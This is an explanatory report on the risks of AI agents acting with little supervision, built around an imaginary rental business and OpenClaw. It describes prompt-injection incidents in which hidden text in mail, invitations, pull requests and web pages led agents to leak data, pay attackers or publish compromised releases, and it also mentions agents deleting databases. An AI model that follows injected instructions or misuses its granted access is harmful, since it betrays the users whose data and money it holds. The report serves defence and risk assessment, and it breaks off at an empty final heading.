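# Economic and security risks of AI agents that act for people with little supervision

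## What an AI agent is and what people hand over to it

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can take actions as well as answer questions. If someone wants to move a dental appointment, a chatbot drafts an email, while an agent with access to the right accounts also sends it, reads the reply and changes the calendar. There is no agreed stricter definition. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an association of large AI developers, defines an agent only as a system that uses external tools to pursue a user's goals. People now grant agents the access they need to read mail, change files and buy things, and let them work unwatched for hours.

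An imaginary holiday-rental business has two owners and no staff. The owners give an agent access to their inbox, calendar and bookings database, as well as a payment card with a limit of $2,000 a month for cleaning, repairs and supplies. The figures are illustrative, but this combination of access is fairly ordinary.

### The loop

Suppose a guest writes to ask whether a stay can begin a day later. What follows is roughly the sequence in OpenClaw's *Agent loop*, a documentation page for the open-source agent OpenClaw:

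1. A message or a timer starts a run. Here it is the guest's email.
2. The software around the model, which engineers call the harness, assembles one long text. It contains the standing instructions, notes about the owners, a description of each available tool, the conversation so far and the new email.
3. The harness sends this text to the model, which either writes a reply or asks for a tool. freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw* describes such a request as structured output that names one tool and the values to run it with: look up this flat, on these dates.
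4. The harness checks that the request has the right form and carries it out. The model itself touches nothing.
5. The result joins the text, and the model receives the whole thing again. Now it may ask to change the booking, then to move the cleaner's visit, then to answer the guest.
6. When the model writes a final reply and asks for no further tool, the run ends and the harness saves the record.

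Other agent software works the same way. Strands Agents' *Agent Loop* describes a cycle in which the model chooses a tool, the software runs it, and the result goes back to the model. The model receives the owners' instructions and the guest's email in one text, which makes prompt injection possible, where the model treats something an outsider wrote as an instruction.

The loop also has no inherent time limit. By default, OpenClaw allows each attempt by a model up to 48 hours. The limit restarts if that attempt fails and a backup model takes over, and users can turn it off. Most runs presumably end in minutes, but the default is permissive compared with what many organisations allow. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) cites a survey in which 68% of those deploying agents limited how far they could go alone, typically to ten steps at most before a person intervened.

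If a chatbot gets a guest's dates wrong, the owner has a chance to catch the error before anything happens. An agent that makes the same mistake changes the booking, sends the guest a confirmation and books the cleaner for the wrong day. The chatbot's error can do just as much damage, but only if a person acts on it.

One user quoted on OpenClaw's website had an agent that misread a reply and started a dispute with the insurer Lemonade. By luck, the insurer then reopened the case it had been about to reject, and the user was grateful. Stein points to agents in live use that deleted databases and exposed hundreds of thousands of patient records, and attributes the difference to their tools. The model determines how prone an agent is to go wrong, but its errors can change things outside the conversation only if its tools allow it.

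### Tools, memory, add-ons and permissions

A tool is a function the agent can call, such as reading mail, running code or making a payment. The rental agent's tools might search the inbox, send a message, edit a booking and charge the card.

Memory is text that the agent saves and reads again in later sessions. In OpenClaw it consists of ordinary text files. *Agents Unleashed*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, lists five files, which cover the user, the agent's identity, rules for its behaviour, its tools, and when to connect to which application. Both the user and the agent can edit them. This is convenient when the agent notes which cleaner the owners prefer, but the agent can also write a mistaken rule about refunds and still be following it months later.

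Add-ons are third-party instructions or software that give an agent new abilities. People share and sell them as "skills", plug-ins or servers, and some are malicious. OpenClaw can also write skills for itself.

A standing permission is access that someone grants once and the agent may use later without asking again. OpenClaw's *Standing orders* recommends this practice and calls it "permanent operating authority". The user writes down what the agent may do, what triggers it, which actions need a person's approval, and when it should stop and ask for help. For example, an order might have the agent handle the inbox at 8 a.m. every weekday without being prompted.

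The approval part of such an order is a checkpoint, where the agent must stop until a person approves. Checkpoints can expire. In one of OpenClaw's sample orders, the owner reviews every social-media post for the first 30 days, after which the agent has standing approval to post. In the sample, this change does not depend on how the first month's posts turned out.

A standing order is also only a text file. The harness loads it at the start of each session, and the model reads it along with everything else. A mailbox password, however, works whatever the file says. If the rental owners write "ask us before any large purchase", they rely on the model to follow that instruction, whereas the card's $2,000 limit holds even if the model ignores all its instructions. The Frontier Model Forum makes the same distinction when it recommends setting limits outside the agent's reasoning, where manipulated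 text cannot override them. People tend to write down only what the instructions allow, but anyone judging an arrangement also needs a description of what the access makes possible.

### OpenClaw

Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, published the software on 24 November 2025 under the name Warelay. It became Clawdbot, then Moltbot after Anthropic complained that "Clawdbot" was too close to the name of its model Claude. Three days later, on 30 January 2026, it became OpenClaw. It has no language model of its own, so the user connects one from Anthropic, OpenAI or another provider. OpenClaw supplies the harness, the memory and the tools.

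OpenClaw runs on the user's own computer, and the user talks to it through WhatsApp, Telegram, Signal or another of the 29 channels it supports. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students who handed it tasks, describes an agent that can run commands on the machine, browse the web, read and write files, and send messages. Many early users bought a small Mac to run OpenClaw and left the machine on day and night.

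When an agent runs on a user's machine, its files and memory stay there, but at every step its software sends the model's provider a prompt that includes any email the agent has just opened. Only a user who also runs the model locally avoids this.

The software spread very fast. Users of GitHub, the site where programmers publish code, mark projects they like with a star. Scientific American's *OpenClaw* counted more than 116,000 stars around the end of January 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that by early February the figure had passed 145,000 and the project had drawn two million visitors in a single week. On 2 March the figure was 247,000. *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* (Cochran, 2026), a post on GitHub's own blog, called it the fastest-growing project in the site's history. Stars are a poor measure of use, since users can give one with a click, without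 handing over a mailbox. A figure of half a million systems, which OpenClaw repeats from the magazine Fast Company, is a closer measure. Microsoft also built its own Autopilot on OpenClaw.

The code changes quickly too. Rudolph (2026), in *OpenClaw 2.0, Accidentally*, counted 106 releases in the 230 days before the big update of August 2026, most of them a day or two apart. Someone who reviewed the program in March, decided to trust it and kept it updated was running quite different software by June that still had the same permissions.

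The access people give agents varies widely. For a test in a simulated world, *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026) gave OpenClaw a mailbox, a Google account, a browser and, where a shop required a sign-in, a stored login written into the agent's memory file. Real users go further. One assistant showcased on OpenClaw's website checks mail, reads private messages, orders things, handles phone calls, and reads and writes a password vault. More cautiously, a friend of the writer of a Scientific American article planned to give his agent a preloaded card with $100 on it.

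Bloomberg Government's *OpenClaw Raises Questions on AI Agents Acting as Trustees* divides an agent's risky access into access to credentials, transaction data and the local computer. It compares the agent to a trustee, whose duty applies continuously, not only when someone gives an order. Agents resemble trustees more in their authority than in the safeguards on it. For example, one user quoted in *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026) found that any account on the computer could read OpenClaw's configuration file.

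### From reading to acting

Stein, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, looked beyond individual programs like OpenClaw and studied the tools that agents use. Most public tools for agents now follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting a model to outside software. Developers publish these tools in small packages called MCP servers, each containing one or more.

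Stein searched GitHub for projects that mentioned such servers and had at least one star, then added entries from a public registry and two well-known lists. After removing duplicates and unstarred projects, he used a language model to keep only working servers with clearly described tools. That cut 73,338 candidates to 19,388 servers, which held 177,436 tools created between November 2024 and February 2026. A model then sorted the tools into those that read data, those that analyse it and those that change something outside the agent. To check the sorting, fourteen people with advanced degrees in machine learning each labelled 100 tools, and they agreed with the model 81% of the time.

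Of the tools that developers had published, 36% act on the world, about 51% only read and 13% analyse. Tools that act rose from 27% of downloads at the start of the period to 65% at the end, and from 21% to 71% among tools from registered companies. Much of the growth came from general-purpose tools that let an agent control a web browser or a whole computer. These are harder to judge than a narrow tool such as a money-transfer function, which has one obvious risk, because a browser can do nearly anything its user can do on a website. Payment tools are still a small share of the total, but the number of servers able to execute payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

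The 65% figure calls for some caution. Stein could match only 3,854 of the servers to download counts, and a download shows that someone installed a package, not that an agent used the tool. The calculation also credits each installation to every tool in the package, so packages with many tools weigh more. About 90% of the downloads were of servers for software development and other IT work. The data mostly exclude the ready-made connectors in consumer chat products, which two rental owners would probably use. The 65% therefore reflects what programmers use more than what small businesses use. These limitations are less likely to explain the direction of the change, which also appears in the company-made tools.

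### What users gain, and three ways to lose it

People grant this access partly because agents can do useful work for them. The writer in Scientific American forwarded some voice memos, and the agent found transcription software, installed it, transcribed the memos and left the text on his desktop. A user in *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* reported spending four days with OpenClaw and a coding agent to replace sales software that cost $3,900 a year, and another ran one assistant for an entire family. Others in the same collection were less happy, including one whose agent used 2.88 million tokens, the units of text that model providers bill for, in half an hour of small jobs such as playing a song.

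These anecdotes don't give an average, but they make the appeal plausible for the rental business. Owners would have evenings free of correspondence, and guests would get answers in minutes. Every restriction on the agent reduces these benefits somewhat. For example, an agent that may not send mail is safer, but the owners would have to go back to answering guests at ten at night.

Along with this gain come three sources of harm, which call for different precautions. One is that outsiders can steer the agent. For example, someone posing as a guest could send an enquiry containing text that leads the agent to forward other guests' addresses. An attacker who finds wording that works can use it again on the same business and on many others.

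The agent can also do harm without an attacker, by cancelling the wrong booking or paying a plumber twice. Such mistakes can happen in any task, even one that involves only trusted people, whereas an attacker looks for the weakest point. The Frontier Model Forum also separates attacks from accidental harm, and adds that the potential damage from either grows with the permissions the user has granted.

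Dependence is the slowest risk to show. The agent may work perfectly for a year while the two owners stop keeping track of the bookings. Then the provider has an outage on a Saturday in August, and neither owner remembers how the bookings fit together. Many agents share the same few models, so one bad update could make thousands fail together, which is known as correlated failure. Stein regards such system-wide harms as mostly theoretical so far.

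## Listing what the agent can reach and who can write to it

Anyone deciding what to entrust to an agent can start by listing everything the agent can read, change or send, and everyone who can write text that the agent will read. Together, these lists give a fair idea of what an outsider could do through the agent.

The list of what an agent can reach should be based on the logins it has, not its written instructions. For each account, the owner should ask what a stranger with that login could do. People tend to underestimate how much an inbox exposes. It holds years of old mail. It also receives password-reset links from other services, so an agent that can read the inbox can often get into accounts that nobody gave it access to.

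An agent's ability to send data out is also easy to underestimate. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) counts any tool that can make a web request as able to do this, even if it only loads an image or offers the user a link to click.

The second list starts with anyone who knows the email address. It also includes people who can send a calendar invitation, share a document or fill in a form that feeds a database, and anyone who runs or comments on the websites the agent visits. Everything they write is untrusted content, meaning content that someone other than the user could have written.

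The list should also include reputable suppliers, since even a cloud provider's error messages can carry instructions to an agent. In December 2026 a developer was using an agent with the official command-line tool of Alibaba Cloud, which rents out computing power. After about an hour of normal work, some queries returned a long block of English text instead of the usual answer. According to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026), the text contained a request for the agent to provide the computer's login name, an email address, the agent's instructions and the tools it was allowed to use. Alibaba Cloud described this as a countermeasure against suspected automated abuse and promised to stop returning such messages as prompts. The developer sent none of this information, and there is no sign that anyone's agent did.

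For the rental business, the lists might look like this:

| Connection | What the agent can read | What it can change or send | Who can write there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inbox | Guests' details, old correspondence, password-reset links | Mail to anyone, deletions | Anyone with the address |
| Calendar | The owners' movements, cleaners' visits | Appointments, invitations | Anyone who can send an invitation |
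| Bookings database | Names, dates, door codes | Bookings and cancellations | Guests, through the booking form |
| Payment card | Receipts and order pages | Up to $2,000 a month | Shops and tradespeople, through product pages and invoices |

Guests can write to the database, although it looks like the safest row because only the owners and the agent can open it. Guests typed much of what is in it, and a box for "special requests" accepts any text.

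### Why models follow injected text

The guest's email reaches the model in the same text as the owners' instructions. The harness can mark the start and end of the email, and developers can train a model to give the owners' instructions more weight, but nothing forces the model to treat the email only as information. Models are useful because they follow instructions in ordinary language, and, as Willison explains, they cannot reliably rank those instructions by source.

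Websites once had a similar problem with SQL injection, in which an attacker types part of a database command into a form and a carelessly written site runs it. Programmers can prevent this by passing the command and the data to the database separately. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) points out that natural language is too flexible for this kind of check.

The owners also would not want an agent that ignored every request in an email. If a guest writes "please send the invoice to my employer instead," a good agent complies. But a thief could write almost the same sentence. The difference is whether the owners would agree to the request, and the email may contain no clue to that.

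The result also varies between runs. A model may ignore an injected instruction many times and then follow it, and an attacker who can email the agent can keep trying. Filters and better training make this less likely, but nobody has eliminated the risk.

Willison named prompt injection in 2022, after SQL injection. In the same year Perez and Ribeiro described how typed input could divert a model from its task or make it reveal its hidden instructions. In 2023 Greshake and colleagues showed that someone other than the user could carry out the attack, by hiding text on a web page that overrode a chatbot's rules when the chatbot read the page. Researchers call this indirect prompt injection, and it matters most to someone whose agent has access to their inbox. Willison complains that many developers confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, where a user tricks a model into producing something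 its maker forbids. These developers then dismiss prompt injection as merely embarrassing for the maker, even though it puts the user at risk.

### The lethal trifecta and the confused deputy

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is a quick test to run on the two lists. An agent is vulnerable to data theft if it can access private data, reads untrusted content and has a way to send data out. Removing any one of these blocks this kind of theft. An agent that reads strangers' messages and browses freely, but holds no private data, has nothing to steal. An agent that holds private files but has no way to send data out may still follow an attacker's instructions, but the attacker won't receive the files.

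Users often assemble the combination without noticing, by adding one tool for files, another for the web and a third for messages. Willison blames the Model Context Protocol for encouraging this by making it easy to mix tools from different sources. The rental owners' inbox alone provides the whole combination, because it contains guests' details and strangers' mail and can be used to send messages.

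The test is about theft, though, and an agent with no way to send data out could still cancel a week of bookings because of an instruction in an email. The confused deputy, an older idea from computer security, covers this better. It is a program that someone without authority tricks into misusing its own authority. The programmer Norm Hardy described the original case in 1988. On a shared computer, a compiler, which translates programmers' code, had permission to write usage statistics into a protected directory that also held the billing file. A user without that permission asked the compiler to save some output under the billing file's name, and the compiler overwrote the billing records. No access check failed, because the compiler had permission to write there.

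Agents can easily become deputies of this kind because people usually give them all of their own access. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Microsoft's office software, works with all of its user's permissions. In 2026 the security firm Varonis found a set of flaws in it, named SearchLeak, that an attacker could exploit if the user clicked a single link. eSecurity Planet's *SearchLeak Flaw Exposed Sensitive Data in Microsoft 365 Copilot* explains that the attacker could have obtained anything the victim could open, including emails, files and login codes. The Next Web reported that the usual filters were unlikely to flag the link because it led to a genuine microsoft.com address. Microsoft has since fixed the flaws.

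For each person on the second list, the owners can ask whether they would let that person do what the agent can do. A guest may change her own dates, for example, but she has no right to see where the other guests live. The agent she writes to, however, can look that up.

### Email, invitations and pull requests

SearchLeak came a year after a better-known flaw in the same product. In January 2025 the firm Aim Security found that a single email from outside a company could make Copilot leak an employee's data. It called the flaw EchoLeak and told Microsoft privately. Copilot could read the employee's mail and every file the employee could open. According to SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot*, the employee only had to ask Copilot later about a subject the email mentioned, without opening the email or clicking on anything. Copilot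 then retrieved the email, treated its contents as instructions, and leaked private information to the attacker's server.

Copilot had no tool for sending mail. The data leaked because the application automatically fetched web content when it displayed the answer, so the "send" column needs to include automatic web requests as well as messages and payments. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, and customers didn't have to do anything. TechRadar's *Microsoft Copilot targeted in first “zero-click” attack on an AI agent* reports that Microsoft had no evidence of anyone exploiting the flaw and said no customer was affected.

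Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first real-world exploit of its kind. "Real-world" here means that the attack worked on a product in use, though nobody is known to have lost data. The basic method was not new. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, grouped it with similar attacks on a dozen earlier products, most of which needed only the same three ingredients.

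*Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) demonstrates attacks on Google's assistant Gemini through calendar invitations, emails and shared documents. Gemini could read all of these and, depending on the device, could also control household appliances and open other apps on a phone. The attack took effect when the user asked something routine, such as what meetings were coming up. In 14 demonstrations, all on their own accounts, the researchers deleted calendar events, extracted emails, located the user, started a video stream, opened windows and switched on a boiler.

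Nassi and colleagues reported this to Google on 22 February 2025. Google responded by asking users to confirm more of the sensitive actions, handling links more strictly and adding software to detect injections. The researchers had rated 73% of the threats they analysed as high to critical risk, and judged that such measures could bring the risk down to medium or below. Both ratings are their own, on a scale they adapted from car security.

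SiliconANGLE's *Indirect prompt injection in Google Gemini enabled unauthorized access to meeting data* (2026) reported that, after the earlier fix, the firm Miggo Security found another way to use a calendar invitation, this time to get at private meeting data, and that Google had dealt with that as well. Gavish (2026), writing for Google's security team in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, accepts that indirect prompt injection can't be solved once and then left alone.

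Open software projects have the same problem, because anyone on GitHub can propose a change to one. The person proposing the change writes the title of the proposal, called a pull request, and many projects now have an agent read the proposal. In April 2026 the security engineer Aonan Guan and two researchers from Johns Hopkins University showed that an attacker could use text in titles and comments to take over agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub. The agents ran in the same environment as the projects' secret keys, and the researchers got them to reveal those keys on GitHub. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* notes that two of the three agents started work automatically. Someone at the project first had to assign the task to GitHub's agent.

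All three companies confirmed the findings, but their repairs were narrow. Anthropic, which rated the flaw critical, removed one tool. Google added warnings to the agent's instructions. GitHub described the problem as a known limitation of the architecture. Guan objected that Google's agent kept the same tools and that Anthropic's still had far more than a security review needs. The companies paid him rewards of $100 to $1,337. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties*, none of them published an advisory, so projects that had used these agents got no official notice to check their keys.

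Guan's objection rests on least privilege, the principle of giving an agent only the access its present task needs. An agent that reviews code has to read the code, but it has much less need to run commands in the same environment as the keys for publishing it.

### Pranks, experiments and crimes

Researchers carried out all these attacks, and many others like them. In *AI agent security*, Constantin (2026) counted four teams that broke agents in four different ways within ten days in July 2026. Such work shows what is possible, and two groups have searched the open web to find out what people actually do.

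*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 archive for nearly 4,000 typical phrases and reviewed the matches. The review confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in a million. The sites' own operators had placed 81% of them. Many operators wanted to expose automated visitors or keep them from using the content, and the most common template was a request for random numbers. Under 2% of the injections were in visitors' comments. Two further sources brought the total to 15,387 injections, about 70% of them in parts of a page that a browser does not display.

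The group also ran 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarised pages containing such text. Smaller models followed the injection in up to 8% of trials when they received the page as plain text. When the page kept its structure, the rate fell to between 0.2% and 1.1%. These results are somewhat reassuring, but most of the texts were crude, and the models only had to write a summary.

Google ran a similar search and found mostly pranks, self-promotion and attempts to turn agents away. A few pages contained instructions for agents to steal data or delete their users' files. Most of these looked like experiments by individuals, and Google saw little sign of the advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025. However, the number of malicious pages grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, though from a small base, so the rise may amount to few pages.

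Both searches relied on known phrases, which miss unusual wording, and the archive they used omits most social media. Neither could cover private mail, where an attacker can choose a specific victim. For the rental owners, eight pages in a million is therefore a rough estimate of what their agent might encounter while browsing, but it doesn't cover what someone might send them.

Criminals have started to use the method too. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes two campaigns that the security firm Zscaler discovered. In one, a fake documentation page instructed coding agents to buy a $3 licence key by paying into the attacker's cryptocurrency wallet. In the other, a page imitated the cryptocurrency service DeBank and included hidden text claiming to be the real site. Zscaler tested the pages on its own agent, running it with 26 different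 models. Four models made the payment. Two accepted the fake DeBank as real, but only when they had no genuine site to compare it with. Zscaler ran these tests in a closed environment, so they don't show how much the criminals earned.

Another fraud was closer to what a small business might receive. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the firm Sublime Security caught false invoices for around $88,000, mostly addressed to financial controllers. Some of the text was made to look like a message from the target company's own chief executive. A person reading the email saw an ordinary invoice scam with a discount about to expire, but the email also contained invisible instructions for any agent that might summarise it or act on it. Fraudsters who already send thousands of such invoices can add a line for agents with almost no extra effort, so this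 seems likely to spread even if it rarely works.

The clearest case of real damage involved Cline, a coding agent. An unknown attacker reportedly injected instructions through Cline's automated system for sorting bug reports, as one step towards obtaining the credentials for publishing new versions. The AI Incident Database records that on 17 February 2026 someone used those credentials to publish an unauthorised version that installed OpenClaw on users' machines. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) reports an estimate of about 4,000 downloads in eight hours, some of which may have been repeats. Cline's developers withdrew the version the same day and found no evidence that user data had leaked. OpenClaw is a legitimate program, but the same access would have allowed the attacker to install a destructive one.

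### Exposed installations and stored passwords

An attacker can sometimes control an agent without an injection. OpenClaw's owner controls the agent through the gateway, the central program that connects the model with its tools and chat channels. If the owner opens the gateway to the internet without a proper login, a stranger who finds it can give the agent orders directly. According to The Rundown AI, a regular installation accepts connections only from the computer it runs on by default. The gateway is then generally exposed only if the owner changes something, perhaps to reach the agent while travelling, and the owner may not realise who else can now reach it.

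Stored credentials make any break-in worse. An agent that works at night needs passwords and keys when nobody is there to type them, so the machine has to store them. OpenClaw 2.0, released on 30 August 2026, introduced a separate store for these secrets, but ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026), a summary of an article in The Register, reports that the store does not encrypt them on disk. Anyone who copies the disk or a backup of it may be able to read them. Encryption would help a good deal against a stolen laptop but less against an intruder on the running machine, because the agent must be able to unlock the secrets there.

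The same release added a sandbox for untrusted code, a closed environment that limits which files, networks and accounts a program can reach, but OpenClaw left it off by default. The release also speeds up installation by postponing the complicated settings. This makes the default matter more, because people who choose the quick installation are probably the least likely to turn the sandbox on later.

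The security firm Trail of Bits audited OpenClaw and confirmed 24 flaws, two of high severity and none critical. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026) reports that by September the developers had repaired all the flaws that required action. The audit also concluded that when an owner withdraws a permission on the first list, the software must enforce this even for tasks already under way. An owner who wants to be certain can stop the running tasks and change the password at the service concerned.

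### Shortening the rental business's lists

The rental owners can shorten the second list only a little, because their business depends on strangers being able to write to them. They could stop the calendar from accepting invitations from unknown senders and replace the "special requests" box with a few fixed choices, but they must keep accepting email from strangers.

The list of what the agent can reach is easier to shorten. The owners can open a separate mailbox for guests and connect the agent only to that, so it can't reach their old correspondence or password-reset links. They can keep door codes out of the bookings database and send them by hand. If the calendar contains only arrivals, departures and cleaning, an intruder can't learn about the owners' own movements from it. The Rundown AI recommends dedicated accounts like these and a separate session for each outside sender, so that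 the agent doesn't process different guests' messages together. Separate sessions offer limited protection if every session can still search the whole database.

They might also use two agents, one to answer guests and another to hold the card. That works only if the second agent never reads what guests write, even in summary. If the first agent tells the second that a plumber needs $400, a guest may in effect have written the payment request.

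With these changes, the agent will no longer recall that a family stayed three years ago and asked for a cot, and one of the owners will have to send out the door codes. The trifecta remains, because the agent still reads strangers' mail, knows who is staying and can reply. But a successful injection would now expose the current guests' names and dates, whereas before it could have exposed years of mail and let the attacker reset the owners' other passwords.

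## Judging protection against hidden instructions

The rental agent must keep reading strangers' mail, so the owners need to know roughly how well it resists instructions hidden there. Developers protect agents by training the model to ignore injected text, adding filters that screen what the agent reads or does, or designing the surrounding software so that untrusted content can't choose the agent's actions. Only the last approach can rule out some attacks altogether, but the agent then usually finishes fewer tasks.

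### Training and filters

Developers train a model to resist injections by showing it many of them and rewarding it for continuing the user's task. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes training against GPT-Red, an automated attacker that the company built for this purpose. The user doesn't have to do anything, and the agent keeps all its abilities. But nobody can check in advance whether the training will work against untried wording. Simpler methods, such as marking untrusted text or repeating the user's request after it, have the same limitation.

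A filter is often a second, smaller model that examines text before the agent reads it, or an action before the harness carries it out. It works best against attacks that resemble known ones, and it raises false alarms. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences on agents built from five models. Two of the filters, PIGuard and ProtectAI, cut the share of ordinary tasks that the agents completed by a quarter to a half, because they removed harmless text that the agents needed. This would be a serious nuisance for a business whose guests write things like "please send the invoice to my employer".

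### How CaMeL keeps an email from choosing actions

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, is the best-known design of the third kind. It builds on Willison's earlier proposal to divide an agent between two models, one that has authority and one that reads untrusted content. Suppose one of the rental owners asks for the plumber's latest invoice to be found and the amount sent to the other owner. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe a process that would run roughly like this:

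1. A planning model receives the owner's request and a description of the tools. It receives no emails.
2. It writes a short program in a restricted form of the programming language Python. The program fetches the plumber's latest email, extracts the amount and sends it to the other owner.
3. Separate software, called an interpreter, runs the program. It stores the email under a name, and the planning model never sees the contents.
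4. A second model, the quarantined one, reads the email and picks out the amount. It has no tools, so it can't send or delete anything, whatever the email tells it to do.
5. The interpreter keeps track of where each piece of data came from. Before each tool call, it checks these origins against any rules that someone has set. One rule might forbid sending private data to a person who has no right to see it.
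6. If the call passes, the interpreter sends the message.

If the plumber's email also contains an instruction to forward the guest list, the program will not do so, because its steps were fixed before the email arrived and none of them forwards the list. This protection works even if nobody recognises the attack.

However, it covers only the choice of actions. The email can still state a false amount, which the quarantined model will pass on. If the program contains a choice, such as paying at once when an invoice is overdue and otherwise waiting, an invoice with false information can determine which it does. The rules in step 5 can limit the damage, but someone has to write them correctly.

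### What CaMeL prevents and what it costs

Much of the evidence comes from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do tasks in a simulated office, bank, chat service and travel agency that contain text injected to divert them. Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted it so that several agents shared each job, and tested five models on 949 attacked tasks each. The attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time on average without CaMeL, and 0.2% when each agent used it. The researchers had set no rules for step 5, so the improvement came from separating planning from reading.

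The average combines very different results from different models. Without CaMeL, 36.1% of the attacks on the older GPT-4.1 succeeded, but none of those on GPT-5.5 did, so CaMeL had no successful attacks to prevent on that model. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that this doesn't show GPT-5.5 is immune, since stronger attacks have worked on every leading model tested on a large scale.

In their tests on a separate set of 112 professional tasks, CaMeL lowered the share of tasks completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. This is partly because the planning model writes its program before it has seen any data, so it needs the format of each tool's answer in advance. An ordinary agent can look at the answer first and adapt. Ma and colleagues also found CaMeL the most effective overall of their ten defences, but it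 reduced task completion the most on four of the five models. In the tests for *ToolFence* (2026), CaMeL also took significantly longer than filters or changes to the prompt, because the programs it writes are long.

Whether CaMeL suits a job depends a lot on how the user words the request. Ma and colleagues sorted requests into three types. Some specify everything, such as a change of address, some leave details to a document, such as "pay the bill in this file", and some leave the action itself open, such as "do everything on my to-do list". A standard attack on an undefended agent running on GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 87.5% of cases where the action was open, compared with 63.9% and 43.3% for the other two types.

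A standing instruction to handle the inbox every morning belongs to the riskiest type. CaMeL also suits it poorly, because the right action depends on emails that the planning model isn't allowed to read. The owners would do better to break the instruction into specific jobs, such as looking up the dates a guest mentions and replying with what is free.

CaMeL can also fail when agents pass work to each other. In one experiment by Peters-Gill and colleagues, a user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a coworker, and the applicant database contained an injected instruction. Three agents, each protected by CaMeL, handled the job. The first two treated the instruction as data, but the coordinating agent then included the summary in its request to the third. The third agent treated the whole request as its user's words and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider as well.

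The rental owners would run the same risk if they split mail and payments between two agents. To address this risk, the researchers sent instructions and data through separate channels. This stopped every attack in their test but lowered the task completion rate by a further 3.2 points.

### The Rule of Two

Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", also from 2025, is much simpler. In any session, an agent working unsupervised may have at most two of three properties: it reads untrusted content, it can reach private data or sensitive systems, and it can change things or communicate with outsiders. If a job needs all three, a person must supervise it. The rule resembles Willison's trifecta, but it covers damage as well as theft because it also includes the power to change things.

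The rental agent breaks the rule. The owners could comply by having it only draft replies, which one of them would send, or by disconnecting it from the bookings and having it answer only from public information, such as prices and house rules. Either change would take up some of their free evenings. The Frontier Model Forum suggests milder restrictions, such as allowing outgoing mail only to approved addresses. That would work for messages to the cleaner but not for first replies to new guests.

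An agent that follows the rule can still do harm. For example, an agent that has no access to private data but reads and answers strangers' mail could promise someone a refund.

Software can also adjust such limits as an agent works. *ClawLess* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that lets an agent use the network freely until it reads a sensitive file, then blocks its outgoing connections. The system can also let an agent use a password without seeing it. Blocking connections this way would suit an agent that does research on the web and then works on confidential accounts. It would not work for the rental agent, which reads the bookings before almost every reply to a guest.

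*Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) describes a system in which the kernel, the innermost part of an operating system, gives the agent access only to the functions its current task needs. Fewer attacks succeeded with this restriction in a test on AgentDojo. The model saw the same list of functions with and without it, so the drop came from the kernel and not from a different prompt.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

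Developers often test a defence against a fixed list of known attacks, but real attackers can reword an attack that fails. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve published defences, each with attack methods that learned from earlier attempts. Attack success rates near zero had originally been reported for most of them. Two of the twelve were mainly meant to stop jailbreaks, and the others prompt injection. The attackers included automated programs with ample computing power and more than 500 people in an online competition.

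Adaptive attacks succeeded against most of the defences more than 90% of the time. Two of the defences, one that marks untrusted text and one that repeats the user's request, had let through as little as 1% of the fixed attacks but let through over 95% of the adaptive ones. For a model specially trained to resist injections, the attack success rate rose from 2% to 96%. Three of the four filters failed in over 90% of cases, and the fourth, PIGuard, failed in 71%. On a selection of the tasks, an automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human attackers collectively succeeded on every task.

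These attackers had advantages that a fraudster writing to a holiday-rental business would lack. When they attacked the filters, for example, their program received each filter's confidence score. Ma and colleagues tried a weaker attacker, which learned only whether each attempt had worked and had six rounds to improve. PIGuard had stopped all the fixed attacks on an agent using GPT-4o-mini, but 28% of the improved attacks succeeded. When the agent used Gemini 2.5 Flash, only 4.6% did. A perfect score against fixed attacks is therefore weak evidence that a defence works, and some of the protection comes from the model the agent uses. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters worth having because they stop some careless attackers.

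None of the twelve defences was designed like CaMeL, which five of the study's researchers had helped create. CaMeL held up against Ma and colleagues' adaptive attacks. They explain that rewording an injection doesn't help against software that tracks where data came from, provided the software's rules are correct. But their attacker didn't know which defence it faced, and one who studied CaMeL's rules for gaps might do better.

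### Reading a vendor's attack success rate

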